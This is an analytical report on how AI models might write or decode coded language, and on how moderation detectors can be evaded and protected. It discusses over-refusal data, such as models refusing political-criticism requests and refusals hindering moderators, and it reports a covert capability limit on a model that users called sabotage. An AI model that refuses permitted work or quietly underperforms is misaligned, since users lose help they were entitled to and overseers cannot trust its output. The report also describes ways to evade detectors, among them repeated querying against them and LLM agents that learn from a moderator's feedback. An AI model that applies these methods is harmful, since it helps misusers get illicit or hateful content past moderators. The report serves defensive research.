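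Each of the 49 trends is based on only six levels, including the unaltered text, and all the sentences are about one subject. The model's answer also depends partly on whether it has learned the medical facts, which is not a factor in detecting an advertisement for "snow". The researchers regard the study as a proof of concept. They share the full dataset only with researchers they have vetted, because the results could help people evade moderation.

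The formula also uses averages, whereas much of the value of querying a detector lies in finding individual wordings that do better than the average. Suppose two wordings have the same level of alteration. Nine-tenths of the audience understands the first, but the detector catches it 90% of the time. Half the audience understands the second, and the detector catches it 10% of the time. With the average U of 0.7 and the average D of 0.5, the formula gives 0.35. Scored separately, the wordings get 0.09 and 0.45, so a writer who picks one at random can expect 0.27, while a writer who tests both can choose the second and get 0.45.

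### A worked example

A seller might choose between plain language, a code that most customers know, and a new code that few know yet. The table gives invented values for each, first with an ordinary detector and then with a better one.

| Wording | U | D, ordinary detector | Score | D, better detector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Familiar code | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
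| New code | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.315 | 0.30 | 0.245 |

The familiar code is the best choice against the ordinary detector. The detector rarely catches the new code, but nearly two-thirds of the customers don't understand it, so it scores slightly lower. The better detector catches most uses of the familiar code, so the new code becomes the best choice, and the best available score falls from 0.36 to 0.245.

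The improvement therefore shrinks the seller's audience by about a third and gives the seller a reason to coin a new code instead of reusing an old one. That result depends on the chosen numbers, but it will be common wherever a detector improves most on codes already in its training data.

The seller's loss may also be temporary, because U rises as customers learn the new code. Against the better detector, the seller is back to the original 0.36 once just over half of customers understand the code, and reaches 0.49 if 70% do. D also rises as the detector's owner collects examples. Which side gains depends on whether customers learn the code faster than the detector improves. A group with a private channel can teach its members in an afternoon, but a platform has to notice the code, label examples and update its system.

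Punishment, like a better detector, would push the seller toward the new code. With a penalty of 0.5 for each detection, the familiar code's score against the ordinary detector drops to 0.06 and the new code's to 0.265, so a seller who expects to lose an account would choose the new code even before the detector improved.

### What repeated queries add

A detector that catches almost everything can still let a wording through if the evader can try often enough. Let p be the probability that one attempt produces a wording that both passes the detector and makes sense to the intended readers. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

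1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 5% chance of finding wording that the detector misses, 20 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 45 tries give 90%. If a better detector cuts the success rate to 1%, 20 tries give only 18%. But about 100 tries bring the chance back to 64%, and a program can make 100 tries almost as easily as 20. Lowering the success rate therefore only delays a persistent evader, in proportion to the reduction, unless queries are expensive or somebody notices them.

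A seller who finds a wording that passes may also be able to use it in many messages and share it with others, so the search takes little effort per message. But wide use gives the platform more chances to notice the wording, through complaints or a sudden change in how people use a word.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Similar wordings tend to fail for the same reason, and some messages may be impossible to disguise without losing their meaning. Suppose only 40% of messages can be disguised successfully, and each attempt on one of those succeeds 12.5% of the time. The average success rate per try is still 5%, but after 20 tries the evader has succeeded with only 37% of messages, and more tries cannot raise that above 40%.

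Feedback has the opposite effect. An evader who learns from each failure should make better attempts later, so the chance of success can rise faster than the formula predicts. Experiments are needed to find out how these two effects combine.

The evader still has to judge whether the readers will understand each wording that passes the detector. A member of the group can judge this from experience or ask somebody. A program searching without a member's help needs another model to stand in for the readers, and the Decrypto results suggest that models are unreliable substitutes for people.

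### Agents that learn from a moderator's verdicts

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, tested what happens when language models can revise their approach after each failure. Two agents tried to exchange particular information in a five-turn conversation, while a moderator, GPT-4o-mini with a keyword filter, checked every turn. If the moderator found a violation, it ended the conversation and gave its reasons. The agents kept a record of past violations and used it to prepare for the next round. The researchers ran 15 trials of 50 rounds each for every condition.

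In the first scenario, a number game, each agent had to convey a four-digit number under a rule against any content about numbers. In the second, a buyer and a seller arranged an illegal pet sale, including the animal, the currency, the time and the place. The researchers chose pets as a less harmful substitute for drugs.

Over the 50 rounds, the agents in both scenarios conveyed more of the information correctly and lasted longer before the moderator interrupted them. Progress was uneven, and in the number game most models peaked around round 20, got worse and then recovered.

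Of the four models that played the agents, GPT-4o did best overall. In the pet trade, its agents completed 136.2 turns, against 74.4 for the runner-up, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's lead was much smaller in the number game, at 84.2 turns to 75.5, and DeepSeek V2 overtook it on accuracy in the last rounds of the pet trade.

Cai and colleagues used these models as their developers supplied them, with no extra training on criminal jargon. Only the agents' notes and instructions changed between rounds, so keeping criminal chats out of a model's training data would not have prevented the improvement. Such data might still make a difference, but the researchers had no jargon-trained model to compare. They suspect that training on social media text would make the conversations more realistic.

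Accuracy in the number game stayed low even at the end. Numbers have few natural associations that the agents could use as hints, and an interrupted conversation counted as zero. The agents did better in the pet trade, but a listener who knew the possible answers would have found guessing easier there. For example, the time was always morning, noon or midnight, whereas each digit of a number had ten possible values.

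The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the moderator's feedback, because every version included it and there was no comparison with agents that simply kept trying without it. The researchers did not test whether the differences between models were statistically significant. Both agents in a conversation ran on the same model, which may have made each other's hints easier to understand, much as programs with identical word embeddings understood each other in Decrypto.

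To find out whether people could follow the conversations, the researchers showed examples to 40 reviewers with no professional moderation experience. Each rated ten conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, realism and how well the hidden meaning came across. Most average scores were 3.4 or higher. The reviewers saw only conversations in which GPT-4o's agents had succeeded, and they knew that the speakers were trying to communicate under moderation. They rated their own understanding but didn't have to state the hidden information. Their scores show that the conversations seemed moderately clear and plausible, but not that customers would understand the message.

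The agents mostly used indirect wording and rarely invented specialised code words. Reviewers sometimes found the pet-trade conversations forced. Cai and colleagues think that commercial models' training steers them towards conventional language and included too few examples of how particular subcultures speak. A moderator's feedback can therefore help a model avoid detection without teaching it to sound like a member of the group.

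### Results against current moderators

More recent evidence suggests that feedback remains effective against much stronger detectors. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts that had already escaped a platform's moderation. The models' average miss rate rose from 38% to 80% over 12 rounds of revision with feedback. The higher figure counts only posts that another model classified as having kept their harmful meaning. When people checked a sample of these posts, they agreed with that classification in 84% of cases.

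Most of the gain came in the early rounds, after which progress levelled off. Later attempts may have repeated earlier failures or run into messages that are hard to disguise. Even a few informative answers can therefore help an evader considerably.

The detector that an evader queries doesn't have to be the one the platform uses. Jian and colleagues rewrote posts to get past one model, then submitted them to another. About half passed the second model and kept their meaning, compared with about three-quarters for the original model, which shows that detectors miss much of the same wording.

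The search also needs a rewriting model that complies with the requests. Against one detector, the success rate was 73% with the researchers' usual rewriting model but only 12% with GPT-5.5, which refused or toned down about four in five requests. The detector's answers were equally available in both cases, so safety training in the rewriting model can protect against this kind of search, at least when the harmful purpose is visible in the request.

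Ordinary moderation training barely helped the detectors. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small open-weights models on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled harmful or harmless. After 12 rounds, one model's miss rate was three points lower than without this training, and the other two models did slightly worse. Such examples teach a detector to recognise past violations, but the search looks for wordings that differ from them.

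A platform can run the same kind of search against its own detector and train the detector on the messages it misses. The fine-tuning experiment didn't test this, because its examples were ordinary posts rather than messages found by a search. Training on the missed messages should raise D for those wordings and similar ones, but an evader who still has access to the detector could then search for wordings it still misses.

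## What misusers gain beyond what they can already do

Marginal uplift is what a misuser can do with a model beyond what the same person could do without it. A drug seller who already knows that buyers call cocaine "snow" gains nothing from a model that suggests the word. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), uses a similar definition, the extra harm that an attacker causes with AI, and judges it by the attack's speed, scale and depth. As a subtraction,

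uplift = harm with the model − harm without it.

The second term is the difficult one, because a misuser who can't get a moderation model trained on criminal chats can usually still use an ordinary chatbot or a downloaded model. Cai and colleagues' agents got better at evading a moderator without any training on jargon. A jargon-trained model should therefore be compared with the best other model the misuser could get, which makes its uplift smaller than that of AI as a whole.

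### Codes that need no model

Two people who trust each other can agree on a code in a minute. If they decide that "the piano lesson" means a delivery, a detector trained on other people's slang will still classify their message as being about a piano lesson. A model could suggest the phrase, but either of them could also think of it. Asking a hosted model might even leave them worse off, since its owner can keep a record of the request.

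Larger groups can also evade moderation without AI. 4chan's users organised Operation Google in 2016, years before chatbots could supply a code. Latin American drug cartels use emoji, slang and ballads about traffickers to get content aimed at minors past filters, according to GNET's *Blurred Lines* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism and technology. The cartels know the local culture, whereas platforms built their filters mainly for established extremist groups and for languages with plenty of training text, such as Arabic and English.

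People who promote eating disorders have been just as inventive. These communities varied their hashtags after Instagram restricted the originals, as Stevie Chancellor and colleagues described in 2016. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time. They also note that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart, so evading the restrictions was probably not the only motive. Anyone can misspell a word, so a model would have added very little.

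### How a public code spreads and wears out

A code meant for a large audience has to spread before it is useful. In *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) used about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms to trace how antisemitic slang spreads from 4chan to mainstream feeds. The research was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. 4chan users continually coin new terms, most of which don't spread. People who are active on both 4chan and larger platforms such as X bring the rest to those platforms. Less radical users then pick them up second-hand and repeat them until they seem normal.

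Benzoni followed four cases, and how far a term spreads seems to depend on how deniable it is. One family of openly abusive compound words hardly spread, with nearly three-quarters of its uses still on 4chan. A mocking word for the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust spread further, because people who miss the reference see only a silly number. Forum users used it at a steady rate for years, and then its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, during the war in Gaza.

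The third term is an insult for junk food. It comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites promote unhealthy food to weaken everyone else. Its use surged in late 2025 with help from health and wellness creators, one of whom used it in 37 videos in six months. Many new users meant only "processed food", and one X user complained that the term had lost its original meaning. A suffix from incel forums spread further, into everyday talk about self-improvement, and extremists now attach it to their own words.

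These groups already have more terms than they use, but they lack people to adopt them. If a forum's users take up only a handful of new words a year, however many they see, a model that proposes a thousand more changes little. But Benzoni didn't count the coinages that failed, so a larger supply might still produce a few more terms that people adopt.

Spreading a code also exposes it to outsiders. The TikTok users who explained far-right codes to newcomers did so in the comments on a video that had 70 million views, according to VOX-Pol, and two researchers could collect those comments by hand. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American campaign group, has publicly explained an antisemitic dog whistle that gained traction only in 2025.

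Some codes, unlike Willie Horton's name, keep working after critics expose them. The junk-food insult has survived because so many people now use it innocently that a platform can't block it without silencing them too. Benzoni argues that moderation systems that compare meanings instead of words also fail, because the term blends in with ordinary talk about food. Buehling (2025) found that conspiracy talk on Twitter and 4chan had converged in style, and that coded language hid racist and antisemitic content beyond the fringe platforms. A propagandist who already has a word like this has little reason to ask a model for another.

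### What faster coining would change

One reason to worry about models is that they can propose replacements for an exposed code within seconds, in many languages, for as long as anyone asks. Something similar already happens with malware. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its programs, then rebuilt them until they went undetected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who used to slow an attacker down with each new detection.

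Malware has no readers, however. A rebuilt program works at once, but a new code works only when its audience has learned it. Suppose that inventing a code takes c days, readers need L days to learn it, and the detector catches it T days after its first use. If the inventor starts on the next code only when the last one fails, the group has a working code for this share of the time:

(T − L) / (T + c)

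The share is zero if L is at least as long as T. The table uses invented values, with c = 1 for a person and c = 0 for a model.

| Type of code | Days to learn (L) | Days until caught (T) | Person invents | Model invents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs teaching, slow detector | 14 | 42 | 65% | 67% |
| Needs teaching, fast detector | 14 | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Needs no teaching, slow detector | 0 | 42 | 98% | 100% |
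| Needs no teaching, fast detector | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A model barely helps with a code that readers have to be taught, because inventing the terms takes so little of the total time. It helps most when readers can guess the meaning immediately and the detector starts catching new terms within a day, as with altered spellings and algospeak such as "unalive". Even then, a person could do equally well by preparing a month's supply of terms in advance. The model's 100% also assumes that its terms work the first time, which results from Decrypto, a game of secret hints, make doubtful.

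The case that a model gives misusers a new ability is stronger when they write in several languages. Someone who can improvise coded terms in one language usually can't do so in ten, and preparing in advance doesn't help. The same applies to using the speech of a group they don't belong to. In both cases the model supplies a skill the person lacks, whereas it mostly saves time when they coin terms.

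### Observed uses and warnings

Criminals use models to write fluently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its members used ChatGPT to create fake personas and write and translate messages, and may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network, in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that the operators of a recruitment scam aimed mainly at Eastern Europe gave Claude clumsy English and asked for a native speaker's version.

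These scams show people using models to pass as someone else, but they aren't cases of coded language, because they depended on victims taking the messages at face value. Much of the gain was probably in efficiency. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the banned users were repeatedly adding AI to methods they already had rather than designing new methods around it.

Extremists seem to be some way behind cybercriminals in their use of AI. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that they have used it mainly for translation and propaganda and, most recently, for planning attacks, with much less sophistication. They are learning, though. Islamic State's Khorasan branch advised supporters on AI tools in June 2025, and some jihadist Telegram channels are now dedicated to teaching the subject. Fortune (2025) quotes a user of a pro-Islamic State website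 who urged others to adopt AI because it is so easy to use. The quote doesn't show that anybody followed the advice, let alone used a model to write in code.

*Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond* (Blasiak, 2025) reports growing evidence that extremists have used AI to mask content from detection, although most of their uses of AI were still exploratory. Masking content can mean altering a picture or video as well as rewording text, so this evidence doesn't establish that models have written coded messages.

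The clearest examples of AI-made material with a coded meaning are pictures. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) describes jihadist images that used religious symbols followers would recognise and mostly left out violence, which might have triggered automated checks. Far-right users generated cute or banal scenes featuring well-known mass murderers, and some of these images drew thousands of reactions on platforms like TikTok. The symbols and jokes already existed in both movements, and image generators gave people a quick way to reuse them.

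Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) also argue, in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, that AI-generated extremist content often falls below the thresholds for moderation, because these focus on obvious names and slogans or on explicit harms such as incitement. This applies to text as well, so a propagandist may be able to get a message through by having a model phrase it mildly, in which case the ability to write in code adds nothing.

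Two other publications offer forecasts, which should not count as observed cases. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* describes how AI agents might identify people vulnerable to radicalisation and contact them through synthetic personas. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely on widely available tools, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

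### What a lack of cases can show

A code that works goes unnoticed, so known cases are disproportionately failures. A platform that finds a coded message usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies that offer hosted models can more easily detect when a model is used this way, because a user who wants a message disguised normally has to tell the model what it should mean. A lack of reports from these companies is therefore stronger evidence that such misuse is rare than a lack of reports from platforms.

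AI companies' misuse reports are still weak evidence of what misusers gain. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse, so a seller who had a chatbot reword one advertisement would be unlikely to appear. Neves adds that these reports have dealt mostly with cybercriminals. Each company also sees only how people use its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or another provider to avoid being watched, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that one operation may use different models at different stages.

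How much silence proves depends on how likely each case is to become public. If that probability is r and the cases are independent, the chance that N cases produce no public report at all is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

If each case has a 1% chance of being reported, the chance that all of them go unreported is 61% for 50 cases but less than 1% for 500. If each case has only a 0.1% chance, even 500 cases would all go unreported 61% of the time. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, but it is presumably higher for large propaganda campaigns, which companies look for and like to publicise, than for drug sellers' advertisements. A lack of reported cases is therefore some evidence that big campaigns rarely use models to write in coded language, but it is almost no evidence about small sellers, and it gives no reason to think the practice is common.

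### Who stands to gain

Small closed groups gain least, because their members can agree privately on what their code means and change it, and nobody outside has to understand it. That agreement provides the secrecy, though a model might make the rest of the conversation sound more natural, particularly in a second language.

A propagandist needs thousands of people to understand a coded term, so it has to be widely adopted. A model could help by writing large numbers of posts that use the term. In Benzoni's account, users who know both 4chan and the larger platforms carry terms across, and repetition then makes them seem normal. A group with few such members could run automated accounts to supply the repetition, in several languages at once. That would be a real gain for a small movement, and it would come much more from reusing terms than from coining them. The accounts would also give the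 platform something to detect besides the words, such as many new profiles posting on the same schedule, and a term that spreads faster attracts attention sooner.

Sellers who must reach strangers can't teach them a code first. Many buyers search for a word they already know, so a seller who replaces it becomes harder to find. Sellers are left with familiar slang, which detectors can also recognize, or new wording that buyers can guess on sight. Rapid rewording helps most with new wording, especially if the seller can test each version against a detector. But sellers can already do fairly well without this help, because other sellers' advertisements show for free what currently gets through. They also need the public code only for first contact, since buyer and seller can then agree on any other code in private.

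Jargon training itself probably most helps outsiders who need to sound like insiders, such as a scammer on an unfamiliar forum, a recruiter from another country or an adult posing as a teenager. Insiders already know the language. The sometimes forced conversations in Cai and colleagues' pet trade suggest that commercial models may not use it well, and training on a group's real messages would correct that weakness.

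If a group talks in public, an outsider can get much of the same benefit by putting sample posts into an ordinary model's prompt, as de Kock and colleagues did when they had Llama 3.3 work out forum slang. A specially trained model therefore offers the greatest advantage when its training text was private. The grooming conversations that the Australian police commissioner offered to industry were private, so most people who might misuse a model trained on them could never have read the originals. Even a small advantage matters here, because a slightly more convincing message to a child could lead to abuse, which is a far worse harm than a few extra drug sales.

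## Restricting what a moderation model may output

An owner who trains a model on private chat logs can still limit what it returns to users. An output restriction uses software or further training to keep some of what the model learned out of its answers, without removing it from the model. The restriction lasts only while the owner controls the model, because anybody with a copy of the weights can run the model without the software and try to undo the further training.

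### Five levels of output

Suppose some colleagues plan surprise parties in a workplace chat that forbids it. One of them writes, "Kettle's on at Sam's on Friday, bring lemons." In their code, "kettle's on" means there will be a party, and "lemons" means presents. The table shows what a moderation model might return under different restrictions, from the tightest to the loosest.

| Level | What the model returns |
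|---|---|
| Bare label | "Violation" |
| Label and category | "Violation: secret party" |
| Explanation of a supplied phrase | "'Kettle's on' probably means a party, and 'lemons' probably means presents" |
| General glossary | All the group's known words for parties, presents and guests |
| Free writing | New messages in the code, or new code words |

If the model outputs only a label, a moderator who doesn't know the code can't check the verdict. If the model flags the message but Sam really is making lemonade, the moderator has no way to notice the mistake. Someone misusing the model can't learn the code from the label either, but can still find out whether a particular wording passes.

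A category lets the platform send the message to the right reviewer and tell the writer which rule it applied. Naming the rule also shows the writer that the model detected the hidden meaning and didn't, say, classify the message as spam.

A moderator can compare an explanation with the rest of the conversation. But an explanation is also much more useful to an evader than a label, because it identifies the words that gave the message away. In Fillies and colleagues' formula, an evader learns only about detection (D) from a label. An explanation also gives a rough indication of understanding (U), since it shows how at least one reader interpreted the message.

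Without a glossary, moderators can't easily search for the group's other code words or train new colleagues. But a glossary also lets a misuser look up the code word for a given meaning, which they need to do to use the code themselves. An explanation only covers a phrase the user already has. Someone with a large collection of posts could still build a glossary by asking about one phrase at a time. They could also give the posts to an ordinary model, so the restriction matters most when the group's messages are private.

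Few moderators need free writing. Those who need it are mostly specialists, such as engineers who write test messages for a detector, or police who run the kind of bot that Barrett imagines. Withholding it from everyone else does little harm to moderation and denies misusers direct help with reusing coded terms or coining new ones. Most reviewers should need only an explanation of the phrase in front of them.

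### Rules on text the user supplies

AI companies already distinguish between text that a user supplies and text that a model adds. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the February 2025 version. That version let models translate, summarise or otherwise transform restricted content, such as dangerous information or sensitive personal data, if the user supplied it. Models could not transform sexual content involving minors, even when the user supplied it.

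The exception makes sense because the user already has the text, as moderators always do. The ban is harder to reconcile with child protection. Taken literally, it would stop an investigator from using the model to translate a seized chat in which an adult sexually exploits a child, although labeling the chat would presumably not count as transforming it. A police force would need a model with different rules to translate such chats.

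OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in practice to the old one, with the strictest prohibitions unchanged, so the exception for supplied text has probably survived in some form. He also notes a new instruction that the model should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

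The exception is weak for coded language because users can ask for translation in either direction. A user could supply the party message and ask for plain English, or supply "Surprise party at Sam's on Friday, bring presents" and ask for the group's way of putting it. In both cases the user provides all the facts. A rule against adding facts is a sensible safeguard for poison instructions, where the facts are dangerous, but it doesn't prevent the model from encoding a message, where the danger is new wording that looks more innocent than the original.

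A better rule would let a moderation model make a supplied message plainer but never more obscure. Software could check this by running a detector on the message before and after the model rewrites it. If the score drops sharply but the meaning stays the same, the model has probably encoded the message. The detector's difficulty with code helps here, because the harder the new version is to detect, the further the score falls. A second model would have to confirm that the meaning is unchanged, but comparing two versions is easier than decoding a message without the original.

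This check is untested. It would also stop some harmless requests, such as toning down an angry complaint, and it would miss cases in which the user never supplies a plain version.

Translation between languages needs similar care. A word-for-word translation of the party message keeps "lemons" and may produce a coded message in the second language. A moderator usually wants a translation that states the hidden meaning, and such a translation is also less useful to someone who wants to post it.

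### Safe completions

A model trained to refuse has to judge the user's intent from the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this judgment is. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions for setting off a firework material from a distance, then refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to judge its answer instead. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or refuse with a reason and a safer alternative. During training, grading models give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

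r = h × s.

Suppose the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. If a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, each gets a reward of 0.1. A general overview that scores 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.54, so training moves the model towards the overview.

The researchers tested this on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, some of which involved hate speech. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit acts.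 Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's more helpful in 30%.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model may give broad overviews of commonly known criminal tactics but not actionable help. For coded language, that would let a model explain why groups use innocent words but not write a message ready to post.

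But the method depends on the grader recognising unsafe answers. If the grader mistakes a coded drug advertisement for an ordinary one, it scores the advertisement well on both helpfulness and safety, and training rewards the model for writing it. The grader also sees the request, so it should catch a user who openly asks for a disguise. Yuan and colleagues report results for hate speech as a whole, not for coded hate separately, so their results don't show how often this problem arises.

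*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious variant that keeps a model's refusals but steers them towards explanations and alternatives. That may satisfy an ordinary user, but a moderator who asked what a message means would still not find out.

### Filters on the answer

An output filter checks what a model has written before the user sees it. A filter that looks for overt abuse misses coded messages, as any other such detector does. It would work better if it also checked the request, where the user often states the meaning openly.

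At the tightest levels, the filter needs no judgement. If the software passes on only "allowed" or "violation", no request can get a coded message out of the model. This also saves computing, because a label needs one token and an explanation may need a hundred. If explanations are allowed, the software could block any that contain a listed code word that isn't in the supplied message. A model explaining "lemons" could then not reveal the group's word for guests, unless that word was missing from the list.

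### Sending requests to a weaker model

Another option is to let a less capable model answer risky requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Automated checks ran on every request and blocked three areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking (Bricken, Murag and Grace, *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, 2026). Coded language was not one of these areas. A request flagged by a biology classifier goes to Opus 5, which knows less biology and can give a malicious user less help (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

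Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier to let through more harmless questions, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. If it missed few of them, roughly 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved questions that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The 85% figure doesn't measure the share of all harmless biology questions that the old classifier blocked, and Anthropic didn't report in its post how much computing the checks require.

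A platform would struggle to justify such a broad filter for coded drug advertisements, which do far less harm than a biological weapon. The case for the filter is stronger with grooming, but moderators who work on grooming also need good answers more than other moderators do.

Routing risky requests to a weaker model works in biology because that model lacks some of the dangerous knowledge. A weaker model will usually be worse at decoding coded language, but it may not be worse at writing it. In Decrypto, simple word-embedding programs kept secrets better than GPT-4o did. Safety training may matter more than ability, since Jian and colleagues' attempts to evade a detector mostly failed when they used GPT-5.5 to rewrite text, which refused or toned down their requests. Routing requests from a strong model that refuses them to a weaker one that doesn't would make matters worse. Allowing the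 weaker model to return only labels would avoid this.

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users couldn't see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch document, in which the company said it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it soon reversed the policy, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

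Users of a moderation model need to know when it withholds something. Otherwise, a moderator might trust a deliberately poor decoding and clear a message that should have gone to the police. Disclosure has a drawback, because an evader learns more from a refusal than from a quietly poor answer.

### What a bare label gives away

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, so n labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty labels could in principle single out one possibility in about a million. In practice each label usually carries less, because some answers are easy to predict. If the detector blocks a share q of the attempts, the average information in a label is

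H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A label of "allowed" or "blocked" carries 1 bit of information when the detector blocks half the attempts and 0.29 bits when it blocks 95%. A score reported to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. An evader therefore learns how the detector works much more slowly from labels than from scores. But an evader can succeed without understanding the detector, since they need only one attempt to be allowed, and a label is enough to show which one was.

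Reporting coarse scores helps somewhat. If the detector reports only "low", "medium" or "high", an evader can't tell a blocked message that scored 0.97 from one that scored 0.88. But moderators would lose a way to sort their queue by urgency, unless the platform showed the exact scores to its own staff.

Delaying verdicts limits how often an evader can learn from a mistake. With one verdict a day, the 12 rounds of feedback in Jian and colleagues' tests would have taken 12 days. But on a live platform, a delay either leaves harmful posts up or makes other users wait for their posts to appear. The platform also can't hide its verdicts completely, since users can usually see whether a post stays up.

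A limit on queries has a similar effect. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, five attempts a day give an evader a 23% chance of succeeding on the first day, but ten accounts with the same limit raise that to 92%. The limit therefore depends on identity checks that can link the accounts. It also has to be high enough for moderators, who may need hundreds of answers a day. Moderators mostly submit different messages, while an evader submits many versions of one, so the owner could limit close variants and leave other queries alone. To compare queries, the owner would have to store them, and some will contain private conversations.

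An owner can also make probing expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to the classifiers with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which are its biology classifiers and two others. It would be a poor fit for detectors of coded language. Coded messages are rare, so most flagged posts would be harmless and most of the people charged would have done nothing wrong. Suspending users who repeatedly probe a detector is easier to defend, and OpenAI's usage policies already warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access.

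### When refusals get in moderators' way

Moderators and researchers have to give models hateful text, and a model trained to avoid such text may not help them. The clearest evidence concerns requests to write it. GPT-5.5's refusals in Jian and colleagues' experiment would have protected a platform from someone misusing the model, but they would also have stopped the platform's own engineers from using it to find the messages their detector misses.

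Refusals can depend on politics as well as harm. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism, including flyers and poems. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that protect it better, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026). A researcher who needs realistic political posts to test a detector might run into the same pattern.

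Refusals to classify are probably rarer. In studies by Carpenter and colleagues and by Firoozfar and colleagues, commercial models classified thousands of posts about drugs and coded language. Those studies don't establish how often a model refuses to explain a hateful message to a working moderator, which a platform would need to know before choosing a model.

An overcautious base model could also hinder moderators at several companies at once. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European civil-liberties organisation ECNL, points out that most platforms fine-tune existing foundation models, so choices made in training one model affect moderation on many platforms.

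### Explanations and appeals

People whose posts a platform removes want to know why, but the platform's explanation may also help someone evade moderation. This conflict is becoming more important as models take over more of the moderation. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes platforms laying off moderators in favour of automated systems. When Meta announced a larger role for advanced models in 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the prospect of better explanations. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with coded language, and urged Meta to publish the results of its tests (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

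The Oversight Board opened a consultation on the use of LLMs in content moderation on 1 October 2026. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (Oversight Board, 2026) asks how platforms should explain models' decisions to users, handle appeals, pass cases to human reviewers, and test and audit the systems. The Board will use the answers and its confidential early access to Meta's system to write guidance for the industry. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, responded that models may improve explanations to users, and stressed that coded hate can look harmless without enough context.

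A label alone would meet few of these demands. The writer of the party message can't contest "violation" without knowing whether the platform objected to the kettle or the lemons. But a full explanation, delivered automatically within seconds, would help people who are trying to evade moderation revise their next attempt.

A platform could show the reviewer the model's full explanation but at first show the writer only the category and the rule. If the writer appeals, a person could reveal which phrase the model flagged and let the writer explain what it meant. Someone trying to evade moderation could also appeal, but they would learn about only one message at a time, have to wait for a human reviewer, and draw attention to their account. Honest users would have to wait too, which matters if the post is about an upcoming event.

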